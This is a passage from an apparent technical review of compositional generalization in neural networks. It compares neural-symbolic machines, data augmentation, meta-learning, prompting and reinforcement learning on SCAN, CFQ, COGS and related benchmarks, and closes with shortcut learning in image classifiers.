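To solve the length split, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, built NeSS, in which a neural network writes instructions for a small symbolic machine that produces the actions. The machine has seven operations, such as reading a word, replacing it with its action and joining stored sequences. For "jump twice", it reads "jump", stores JUMP, reads "twice" and joins the stored sequence to itself. This works equally well whether the sequence has one action or sixteen. NeSS scored 100% on the random, jump, "around right" and length splits in all five runs.

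The training data contains no correct instructions to copy, so the program searches for instructions that produce the right actions, starting with the shortest commands. It then groups words that lead to the same operations into categories, such as "walk" with "jump" and "twice" with "thrice".

Without these categories, accuracy fell to about 20% in three of five runs. A main cause was that the length split's training data lacks the template "around right thrice". Given "jump around right thrice", the network could apply "thrice" to "right" before applying "around", which gives 16 actions instead of 24. The training data shows the correct order for "twice", and the shared category extends that order to "thrice".

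NeSS's seven operations suit SCAN better than other languages. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) adapted NeSS to PCFG, a benchmark of nested operations on strings of letters. NeSS scored about 0%. Its operations could not express PCFG's functions with two arguments, and long sequences made the search for instructions much harder.

Their own system, NSR, arranges the words of a command in a tree and gives each word a small program that acts on the results of the words below it. It finds these programs by combining general operations, such as adding one, testing whether two values are equal and joining lists. NSR scored 100% on the same four SCAN splits and on PCFG. Its parser learned to treat the five verbs alike without being given information about which words were interchangeable.

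General building blocks are not enough to make a system generalize. Li, Zhu and colleagues prove that the Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine (NSR) could fit any finite dataset with a program that lists the answers. NSR generalizes because it treats a command as a tree of reusable parts. It gives each word a fixed program, so the researchers expect it to have difficulty with real tasks such as translation, where one sentence can have several correct answers.

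### Trees and sketches for CFQ

The order of the clauses in a CFQ query doesn't affect its meaning, but an ordinary decoder has to write them in alphabetical order, with each clause depending on the ones before it. In *Hierarchical Poset Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Language*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that a decoder trained this way would leave out a relation it had never seen together with the previous one. Their decoder predicts such relations independently of each other.

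It also starts with a sketch of the query that omits all names and merges parts with the same connections. In the question about a male film director who edited and directed M0 and M1, the two relations become one node and the two films become another. A later stage fills in the names and expands the sketch into separate clauses, so the network doesn't have to work out how many clauses two verbs and two films produce. Ordinary networks often got this number wrong.

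The system averaged 69.0% on the MCD splits, compared with less than 20% for ordinary networks. When Guo and colleagues used a standard sequence decoder for the sketch, the average was still 56.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the sketches and the later stages, and a smaller part from ignoring the order of clauses.

*Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2021) reported 90.9% on the same splits with LeAR. One part of the system builds a tree from the bottom up by repeatedly joining the highest-scoring pair of neighbouring pieces. Another part assigns a meaning to each phrase and an operation to each point where phrases combine. For CFQ, LeAR uses only two operations, one that works like "and" and one that connects a relation to its argument.

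The design turns the principle of compositionality into a constraint on the model:

m(f(e₁, …, eₖ)) = g(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here m gives the meaning of an expression, f is a grammatical rule that joins k expressions, and g is the matching operation on their meanings. LeAR also replaces the vector for a finished phrase with one of a few category symbols. "M0" and "the editor of M0's sequel" can then get the same symbol, so a longer phrase does not change the rest of the tree.

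LeAR also scored 97.7% on COGS. When Liu and colleagues replaced the component that builds the tree with one that represents each stretch of words separately, LeAR's CFQ score fell to 30.4%. They acknowledge that experts must write a new set of operations for each task. LeAR works best when every part of the meaning has its own words, so "brother" is awkward because it expresses both "sibling" and "male".

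### SLOG without hand-written rules

AM-Parser, the best earlier system on SLOG (the extension of COGS), also depends on rules written by an expert. A neural network labels each word with a type, and the rules combine the types. AM-Parser scores 70.8%, compared with 27.1% for a Transformer trained from scratch.

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) replaces the rules with a neural cellular automaton, a row of cells with one cell for each word. BERT, a pretrained language model, first converts the words into vectors, and the system reduces each vector to one of 32 codes. Each cell then updates repeatedly, using only its own state and those of its two neighbours. Because every cell follows the same learned procedure, the system can apply it to a deeply nested sentence just as it does to a short one.

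The system scored 67.3%, with 100% on 11 of the 17 categories, including clauses nested five to twelve levels deep. But it scored 0% on prepositional phrases attached to subjects, where ordinary Transformers also fail on COGS. It also failed on questions about an object, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?".

AM-Parser scores 57.6% on the subject case. Wei attributes this to its rules, which ignore direction and so treat a phrase to the left of the verb like one to the right. The expert had thus supplied an equivalence that Wei's system failed to learn from its training data.

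The title of Wei's paper also needs some qualification, because a hand-written grammar produced the network's training targets. Wei chose 24 grammatical types and wrote explicit rules for merging them. A parsing program used these rules to work out the steps for each training sentence, and the network learned to reproduce the results. At test time, the network does the combining.

### Recombining training examples

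Researchers can also change the training data instead of the network. Jacob Andreas's GECA, short for "good-enough compositional data augmentation", finds fragments that occur in similar contexts and swaps them to make new examples. In the jump split, "walk" and "jump" both occur as complete commands, so GECA can turn "walk twice" with the answer WALK WALK into "jump twice" with the answer JUMP JUMP. An ordinary network then trains on both the original and new examples. Chen and colleagues list GECA's scores as 87% on the jump split and 82% on "around right". In a later variant by Akyürek and colleagues, a generative model recombines the training examples.

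One objection is that "jump twice" is a test command, so the method may recreate the test set. Of the 7,706 commands in the jump test, 6,824 contain "jump" exactly once, and swapping one verb in a training command can produce any of them. The other 882 need a second swap. With enough swaps, the network could train on every test command and its correct answer, and the test would no longer require it to handle anything new.

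The program never uses the test set. Its swapping rule is a guess about the language based on the training data, and people make much the same guess when they hear "dax" used as a verb. That seems a good reason to credit the whole system with the result, but the score gives little evidence about whether the network itself can combine known parts.

The guess can also be wrong. "Turn" and "walk" both occur before "left", but swapping them in "walk twice" gives "turn twice", which is not a SCAN command. Swapping one verb for another doesn't make an answer longer, and *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes in its review of earlier work that data augmentation had not solved the length split.

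### Practising on many small languages

Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In Lake and Baroni's 2023 study in *Nature*, each task, or episode, has its own small invented language. An episode might show that "dax" means a green circle, "dax fep" means three green circles and "zup" means a red circle. The network must work out that "zup fep" means three red circles. The words change meaning in the next episode, so the network has to infer the rules from each episode's examples instead of memorising what the words mean.

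Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 such grammars. It had to answer new questions and also copy the answers to the examples it had just seen. Its most systematic training run beat the average human score on the final test.

The main criticism is that the network practises the same kind of composition it is tested on. The words and grammars in the test are new, but they come from the same family as those in training. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results support this, since the network failed on repetition rules just outside its training range. People have also had years of practice with language, so practice alone does not disqualify the result. But the result does not show how far the network's ability extends beyond the family of grammars it trained on.

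Two earlier systems for SCAN raise the same issue. The first, a 2019 network that used meta-learning, was trained with the four verbs assigned to the four actions in different ways. According to Chen and colleagues, it scored 99.95% on the jump split but 16.64% on the length split. The second, from *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), takes 100 training examples and generates a grammar that explains them. It scored 100% on all four splits. But Chen and colleagues note that it had been trained on grammars much like SCAN's, with four to nine rules for single verbs and three to seven for words such as "twice". It also had to generate many candidate grammars and check them against the examples. Without this search, it scored 3.5% on the jump split.

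### Compositional-ARC

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) applied Lake and Baroni's method to spatial puzzles. Each puzzle shows coloured objects on a ten-by-ten grid before and after a change. An object can move, rotate, flip, grow or change colour. Its shape, colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each signal one change. In one episode, the shape means "rotate clockwise", the colour means "move right" and the neighbour means "grow to the left".

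The network receives 12 examples, six with one signal and six with two, and then has to predict what happens to an object with all three. Mondorf and colleagues trained a Transformer with 5.7 million weights on 82,908 episodes and tested it on 8,546 others. The table gives the percentage of grids each model got completely right. In the easier version, the models received three examples of the full three-part change.

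| Model | One- and two-part examples | Three-part examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small Transformer with meta-learning | 78.26 | 99.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.66 | 30.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 22.28 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.53 | 64.04 |

The three general-purpose models have been superseded, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The comparison was also uneven, because those models had only a prompt, while the small Transformer had trained on tens of thousands of these puzzles. A specialised language model with eight billion weights scored 0.70% without further training and 78.20% after training on the examples in the test episodes. This suggests practice on this task accounts for much of the gap.

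The small network's training episodes also included three-part changes. It might train on moving, rotating and flipping an object, for example, and then be tested on moving, rotating and enlarging one, so only the particular combination was new. Without the two-part examples, accuracy fell from an average of 86.73% over four data splits to 21.01%, so the network depended heavily on examples that combined the changes in pairs. Its success still shows that the method works outside language, but not that the network could generalize from pairs to triples without training on triples.

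### Rewarding compositional representations

The methods so far judge a network by its answers or restrict how it produces them. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, look at its hidden states instead. If the network represents "jump twice" compositionally, its vector for the phrase should be predictable from its vectors for the parts. They train a small extra function to make this prediction and call the average error homomorphism error:

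HE = average of d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))

Φ(e) is the network's vector for expression e, ∘ joins two expressions, ⋆ is the learned function, and d is the distance between the predicted and actual vectors.

Researchers trained very small Transformers on a language like SCAN, with meaningless words such as "foo" inserted into the commands, and tested them on longer commands without these words. As the number of inserted words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the error for words like "twice" rose about sixfold. A curve based on this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, though over a range of only five percentage points.

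An and Du then added the error to the training loss. This lowered the error and improved accuracy on the longer commands (p = 0.023). This is evidence that the extra training goal helps, but the networks' accuracy started below 50%, so they were far from solving the task.

It is less clear that the goal makes the representations compositional. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the extra function receives both vectors during this training. It could therefore predict the phrase vector perfectly by averaging them, whatever they represent. A better test would use a phrase vector that the network computes independently of this average.

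### What the designers supplied

The table shows what designers supplied and the resulting percentage scores on SCAN. It includes a network by Gordon and colleagues that receives ready-made groups of interchangeable words.

| Method | Supplied by the designer | Jump | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic attention | Separate streams for meaning and order | 91.0 | 15.2 |
| Primitive substitution | Separate vectors and pressure to discard information | 98.8 | 20.3 |
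| Gordon and colleagues' network | Groups of interchangeable words | 99.1 | 15.9 |
| GECA | A rule for swapping fragments | 87 | not listed |
| Meta-learning (2019) | Practice with reassigned verbs | 99.95 | 16.64 |
| Grammar synthesis with search | Practice on grammars like SCAN's | 100 | 100 |
| NeSS | Seven operations and short commands first | 100 | 100 |
| NSR | Trees and general programming operations | 100 | 100 |

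Many kinds of help are enough for the jump split, where the system mainly needs to treat "jump" like the other verbs. The three systems that solve the length split all use a symbolic program to assemble the final answer. They still have to learn what "thrice" means and when to apply it, but the program then carries out the repetition exactly, so the network doesn't have to keep count over 48 actions.

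The training examples alone don't rule out a language in which "jump" can only stand by itself, so a designer has to supply some extra help. The important difference between designs is how closely that help fits the test. Telling a model which verbs are interchangeable gives it most of the answer to the jump split. NSR's trees and list operations provide less of the answer, and the same design also works on PCFG. LeAR is in between because it learns to build its own trees but needs a new set of operations for each task.

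## How pretrained language models score on SCAN and CFQ

A pretrained language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about language, though it has no component designed for SCAN or CFQ. Researchers can fine-tune it by continuing its training on the benchmark's training set, or prompt it by putting worked examples before the test question, which leaves its weights unchanged.

The choice between fine-tuning and prompting makes a large difference on SCAN's length split. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues, 2022) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion weights scored 8.2% after fine-tuning on all 16,990 training commands. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google, 2022) reports a score of 99.7% for a later GPT-3 model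 prompted with 22 worked examples.

### Splitting a command before translating it

The simplest prompt shows a model a few questions with their answers. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning behind each answer, so that the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits the problem into easier ones and then solves them in order, with its earlier answers in view. It handles "look around right thrice and walk twice" as follows:

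1. The first prompt contains eight worked decompositions and then the command. The model replies with a list of shorter commands: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. The second prompt contains 14 worked translations and then "look right". The model answers "TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK", where TURN_RIGHT is the prompt's name for RTURN.
3. A program adds this answer to the prompt and asks for "look around right". The model can build on what it has just written, and answers ("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4.
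4. In the same way, "look around right thrice" becomes ("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3, and "walk twice" becomes "WALK" * 2.
5. The last request is for the whole command, and the model joins the two pieces. A script then expands the shorthand into 26 actions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the length split for three OpenAI models. The figures for text-davinci-002 come from a sample of 100 commands.

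| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 translations, explanations and shorthand, so the improvement came from the decomposition stage, and explanations alone did not help. Zhou and colleagues got the same success rate with code-davinci-002 on SCAN's other splits and on the full dataset.

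The best model made only 13 errors on the length split. In seven, it treated "after" as "and", and in the other six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around". For example, given "run around right thrice", it correctly translated "run around right" as a turn and a run repeated four times, but then wrote nine repetitions for the full command instead of twelve.

### What the prompt supplies

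Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover everything that SCAN commands can mean, which changes the test. A SCAN training set is large but has a deliberate gap, and the network has to infer what is missing. Someone who writes a prompt by hand knows all the rules and can make sure the examples cover them.

One of the eight decompositions shows how to split "look around right thrice and walk", which needs 25 actions and so belongs to the length split's test set. The decomposition shows that "around" applies before "thrice", though it does not include the translation. In the length split's training set, these two words occur together only with "turn", never with "look" or another ordinary verb. The chain-of-thought prompt had no decompositions, so some of the gain from 16.2% to 99.7% may come from this extra information, as well as from solving the pieces in order.

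The result still shows considerable ability, because code-davinci-002 applied the rules in 22 examples to thousands of longer commands, whereas a network trained from scratch could learn almost nothing from so few. The test is closer to the experiment in which Lake and colleagues taught people a small invented language from 14 study items than to the original SCAN test.

The shorthand also makes the task easier, because the model can write "* 4 * 3" and leave the script to produce the 24 actions. Zhou and colleagues adopted it because the models could read only about 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. In a separate test, they gave the models a few examples of how to expand such expressions, and accuracy was 99.7%. If errors in translating commands and in expanding the shorthand are independent, a model that did both would still get about 99.4% right. The models can therefore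 write long sequences, although the shorthand lets them work out how the parts of a command combine before anything has to be counted out.

Bueno and colleagues had text-davinci-002 write every action itself. Their prompt had nine examples, none with more than 22 actions, the limit in the original training set. Each example explained the command and then numbered the actions. For instance, the answer to "jump twice and walk twice" was JUMP 1 JUMP 2 || WALK 1 WALK 2, with the bars marking the end of a phrase. The table shows the model's accuracy on 400 test commands.

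| Prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Explanations only | 2.5% |
| Numbered actions only | 22.5% |
| Numbered actions, then the explanation | 30.0% |
| Explanation, then numbered actions | 95.2% |

The model needed both the explanations and the numbers. With explanations alone, it could describe a command correctly and then get stuck repeating part of the answer. The numbers helped it keep count. The explanation has to come before the answer because a language model writes one token at a time and can use only what it has already written.

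A program has to remove the numbers before scoring, just as a script has to expand the shorthand. Bueno and colleagues' result suggests that the model lacked a reliable internal counter, since deleting the numbers is trivial and the model had already produced the whole sequence in the right order. They draw a broader conclusion, that Transformers are poor at handling long runs of repeated symbols.

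### Parsing CFQ questions by prompt

Splitting a SCAN command is much like splitting an arithmetic expression, because words such as "twice", "around" and "and" always apply in a fixed order. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) give three reasons why this approach is not enough for CFQ. Splitting an English question requires grammatical analysis. CFQ also uses more than 50 Freebase types and relations, whose names a model can hardly guess, and examples of all of them would not fit in one prompt. The same phrase can also have different translations. For example, "a art director" (an error in the generated English) becomes a clause that links a person to a film in one question and a clause that states a person's profession in another.

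Their method, dynamic least-to-most prompting, builds a new prompt for each question. Take "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed":

1. A series of prompts asks the model to find the subclauses, noun phrases and verb phrases, label them, and put the verbs in a standard form. The result is a tree that shows how the parts of the question fit together.
2. A program reduces the tree to its outline, "What V N that M and M V", where V is a verb, N a noun and M a name. It then searches a pool of 1,000 training questions for ones that match as much of the outline as possible. It also looks for examples of the smallest phrases in similar surroundings. For "M1 and M2 employed", it prefers a question with "M1 and M2 produced" to one with "art director employed". It chooses between 4 and 35 examples in all.
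3. The model translates a series of simpler questions, such as "What was produced by an art director", and works up to the full one. Each is a complete question, so the model never has to translate a phrase without its context.

With code-davinci-002, this method scored between 94.3% and 95.5% on CFQ's three MCD splits, averaging 95.0%. The best earlier system, LeAR, averaged 90.9%. On COGS, the method scored 99.2%.

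The CFQ result is a better test of new combinations than the SCAN one. Drozdov and colleagues drew the pool at random from each split's own training set, so it contained none of the combinations that the split holds back. The 1,000 questions are about 1% of that training set, but this figure excludes the examples in the parsing prompts and a fixed list of basic examples that greatly improved the score. So the researchers still supplied a good deal of grammar by hand.

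They also spent about an hour replacing 52 Freebase names with readable ones, such as "art_directed", and removed clauses that added no information. To check whether these changes made CFQ easier, they fine-tuned T5, an earlier pretrained model from Google, on the modified data, and its scores changed by only one or two points. This doesn't fully settle whether the changes help a prompted model. A fine-tuned model is trained on each name many times and can learn it whatever it looks like, while a prompted model has only a few examples and can make more use of a name that resembles the English verb.

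Decomposition mattered much less on CFQ than on SCAN's length split. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, code-davinci-002 scored 80.8% with ordinary examples, 87.2% with chain of thought and 94.4% with dynamic least-to-most prompting. Voting over 16 answers to each question gave the first two methods some extra help. Even so, the model could answer 81% of the questions without decomposing them, so it had already overcome most of the difficulty that makes networks trained from scratch fail.

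### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

When researchers fine-tune T5 to write the answer directly, larger versions score higher on CFQ's MCD splits but lower on SCAN's length split. Drozdov and colleagues list average MCD scores of 34.6% for the base version and 49.5% for the version with three billion weights. On SCAN's length split, Bueno and colleagues list 14.4% for the base version, 3.3% for the three-billion version and 2.0% for a version with 11 billion weights.

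The training objective might be part of the problem. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each symbol of the correct answer from the correct symbols before it. It gets no feedback on the complete answers it generates. Fu and Liu tested whether such feedback helps by using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have roughly eight and seven billion weights. Reinforcement learning alone was unstable, so they first fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way.

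For each training example, the model writes eight answers with some randomness, and the program gives each a reward r. The method, called group relative policy optimization, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and penalizes moving too far from the starting model.

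Fu and Liu compared two rewards. The binary reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The composite reward gives partial credit:

R = 0.1 × (share of the correct actions that appear) + 0.2 × (share of positions with the right pattern)

The pattern records only which actions in an answer are the same. For "jump twice and turn left", the correct answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN, which has the pattern x₁ x₁ x₂ and earns the full 0.3. The answer JUMP LTURN earns 0.1 for containing both correct actions and 0.2/3 for matching the pattern only at the first position, or about 0.17 in total. WALK WALK RTURN earns more, 0.2, because its pattern is perfect even though every action is wrong. The binary reward gives both wrong answers 0.

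The table shows the percentage of exact matches after each kind of training.

| Model and training | SCAN, length | CFQ, MCD 1 | CFQ, MCD 2 | CFQ, MCD 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, fine-tuning only | 11.9 | 91.0 | 74.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama, binary reward | 18.5 | 91.4 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| Llama, composite reward | 23.4 | 92.1 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning only | 18.4 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
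| Qwen, binary reward | 22.7 | 89.2 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen, composite reward | 21.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 | 75.9 |

Nearly all of the progress on CFQ came before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone brought these models to averages of about 80%, compared with less than 20% for networks trained from scratch, and reinforcement learning then added two or three points. It added more on the length split, but scores there stayed low. The two rewards worked about equally well, so partial credit seems to matter little.

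Reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce, and barely increased the number of questions they could answer. On the length split, fine-tuning alone scored 11.0% with a single answer per question, and training with the composite reward scored 23.9%. When Fu and Liu let the models answer each test question ten times and counted a success if any answer was right, the scores were 23.8% and 24.4%. On the third MCD split, the two methods were also almost level after ten attempts, at about 83% and 84%.

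The ceiling on the length split is close to 20%, the score a model would get if it failed only on commands whose templates are missing from the training set. The models' wrong answers were often nearly right. With the composite reward, Llama's outputs matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions on average, but only 23% were exactly correct.

These appear to be the newest published scores of pretrained models on SCAN and CFQ, and both models are small and date from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on either benchmark. A model from 2022 reached 99.7% on the length split with a suitable prompt, so 23% is not the limit of what language models can do on that split.

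### Writing out the steps

More recent experiments on other tasks help explain why a model can succeed when it works step by step but fail when it has to answer at once. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight model, to apply chains of operations to strings of six symbols. The five operations include reversing, duplicating and rotating a string. They trained some models to write out the result of every operation and others to give only the final string.

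| Training chains | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| One step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The model that wrote out its steps could handle chains three times as long as any in its training data. It could also use an operation in a new setting, much as SCAN's jump split requires. When "reverse" appeared in training only by itself, accuracy on nine-step chains was 87.1% with written steps and 5.5% without.

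Liang and colleagues attribute this to the model using the same learned procedure at every step. Each step in a long chain can be familiar even when the whole chain is new. They prove that the model's expected error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of its expected errors on the individual steps. The constant depends on how much the model writes per step, not on the number of steps.

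Errors still add up, and in the experiment they grew faster than they would have by accumulation alone. If the model trained on three-step chains had kept its three-step success rate for each group of three, it would have got 98% of nine-step chains right, but it got 79%. Later steps must have been harder than early ones, probably because long chains produce strings and lists of pending operations unlike those in training. The proof accounts for such differences with an extra term that weakens the guarantee.

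Each written step also has to include everything needed for the next one. In the full format, each line gave the current string and the remaining operations. In the experiments where one operation appeared only by itself, removing the input string and the list of remaining operations lowered accuracy on seven-step chains from 85.4% to 67.6%. Least-to-most prompting meets the same requirement by adding each answer to the prompt.

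However, models that can do the individual steps can't always combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Reinforcement learning on single-step tasks improved performance on those tasks but did little for combined ones, while training on combined tasks improved both.

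The gap was widest when the model had to work through several branches and then merge their results. On these problems, the score of the model trained on single steps fell to almost zero as the problems grew, although it made few mistakes on the steps themselves. In the other experiment, training on three-step chains prepared models for long chains much better than training on single operations did. In both cases, the models needed some practice at carrying a result from one step to the next.

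He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written solutions generated by a program. Fine-tuning worked well on problems of the size seen in training but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. The rewards depended only on the final answer, but the models could reason before giving it. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning helped more here than on SCAN's length split, where Fu and Liu's models learned to write only the action sequence.

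### Whether pretraining gives away the answers

SCAN and COGS control the contexts in which words such as "jump" and "hedgehog" appear in their training data. But a pretrained model has almost certainly already been trained on sentences in which somebody sees a hedgehog or is told to jump twice. Its score may therefore reflect what it learned about these words during pretraining.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that replacing the controlled words with words that can't have appeared in the pretraining data sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining. The obvious explanation is that pretraining had given the models an unfair advantage.

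An earlier experiment with T5 on COGS shows that the drop has more than one cause. T5 scored 83% with the original words and between 64% and 69% with invented strings such as "bahufowu". T5 also did worse when the strings kept the roles they had in training, with accuracy falling from 97% to between 70% and 78%. When the strings took on new roles, accuracy was between 74% and 80%. Since the new roles were no harder than the old ones, most of this drop seems to occur because the strings are unfamiliar, rather than because T5 can no longer use what it learned in pretraining about how the original words appear in sentences.

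The result changed when each controlled word became a new symbol with a random vector. T5 then got 79% right in familiar roles and only 37% in new ones. A smaller T5 scored 28% overall with full pretraining and 75% with none. The pretrained model had evidently learned the new symbols without learning to treat them like its other nouns. Something similar happened with "jump" in Lake and Baroni's network. A model with a general rule for nouns would do equally well with "hedgehog", "bahufowu" and a new symbol.

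*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) partly answers the objection. Models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also did much better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, so exposure to similar English sentences can't explain all of the gain. The control isn't perfect, because code contains English words in names and comments. But the kind of data clearly matters, since pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered the scores. Pretraining on language or code seems to teach a model something that helps it combine parts in general.

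Structures are much harder to control for than words. A prepositional phrase attached to a subject, as in "The cake on the table burned", is ordinary English, and researchers can't replace it with an invented structure without changing the task. If a pretrained model gets such sentences right, it may have learned the structure during pretraining, before it saw the COGS training set.

The model's training data may also have included the benchmarks, since SCAN and CFQ have been public for years. Drozdov and colleagues reply that memorized answers would also have helped with ordinary prompts, which gave worse results. They add that their method makes the model translate intermediate questions that it can't have seen. The first argument is convincing for SCAN's length split, where the model scored only 16.7% with ordinary prompts, but weaker for CFQ, where it scored about 81% with them. The readable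 Freebase names make word-for-word recall of the CFQ queries unlikely, but the model could still have learned the typical forms of CFQ questions.

A translated benchmark is another check, because its commands are less likely to be in the pretraining text. In *mSCAN*, Reymond (2025) worked with native speakers to write rules that translate SCAN into Mandarin Chinese, French, Hindi and Russian, and tested several open multilingual models by prompting. The full results are under embargo until July 2027.

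### Asking the model for the rules

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that no split can solve this problem, because nobody can guarantee that a combination is new to a model with a vast pretraining corpus. Instead of splitting the data, they show the model every example in a small dataset and ask it to write a program that produces the outputs from the inputs.

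Each input is a string of four letters, and each letter has two possible values, so there are 16 inputs. Each output is a grid of 16 cells, and each letter controls four of them. A program that has found this rule needs eight entries, one for each value of each letter. Every entry links one letter to four cells and so has a size of 5, which gives a total of 40. A program that has found no rule can list all 16 examples. Each of those entries links four letters to 16 cells, for a total of 320. Xu and colleagues add 20 for every wrong output and convert the total size L into a score from 0 to 100:

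score = 100 × (320 − L) / 280

The study tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, all now superseded. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 and GPT-4o scored 0. When each letter controlled four randomly placed cells, no model averaged more than 10. The rule is equally short in both versions, so the models did well only when the layout was familiar.

On the random layouts, o3-mini's programs produced almost no wrong outputs, but they scored 0.7 because they were little more than lists of the examples. They gave the right answers without using the parts, like Evans's speaker who memorised 100 sentences, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown this.

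Xu and colleagues' test measures whether a model can write down a rule, which SCAN and CFQ do not measure. Its weakness is that a model may be able to apply a rule without being able to write it down, just as most people speak their first language well but can't write its grammar. A model that lists 16 examples in a program might still predict a missing one correctly, so a low score is not evidence that the model would fail on new combinations.

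## Why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar images

An image classifier can also give right answers without having learned the rule its designers intended. Given a picture, it scores each class on a fixed list, such as "cow" and "camel", and picks the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers that did well on held-back ImageNet photographs have often done much worse on pictures of the same objects taken elsewhere or in other ways, commonly because they had learned a shortcut.

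### How ordinary testing selects the worse rule

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and the two are equally common. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background indicates the right animal 95% of the time. Shape is harder to make out and is right 90% of the time. Someone then uses the classifier in a region where the cows are usually on sand and the camels on grass. The background is now right only 5% of the time, while shape is still right 90%.

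| Rule | Random split | New region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the background | 95% | 5% |
| Follow the shape | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who compares the two rules on a random split will keep the one that fails in the new region. More photographs from the old region would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

Using both cues doesn't help either. If their errors are independent, the cues disagree on 14% of the training photographs, and the background is right in about two thirds of those cases. The classifier that is most accurate on the training data therefore follows the background whenever the cues conflict, so it also scores 5% in the new region.

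In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could be anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by position.

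Shape and position both predict the answer perfectly in those training pictures, so the network's design determined which one it used. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture.

### Texture and shape

Classifiers can also use surface texture as a shortcut. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with 1,280 pictures in which texture and shape conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of 16 categories.

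When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17% and 43% of the time.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones. So the same architecture could learn either rule, depending on its training data. Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs brought it to 76.7%.

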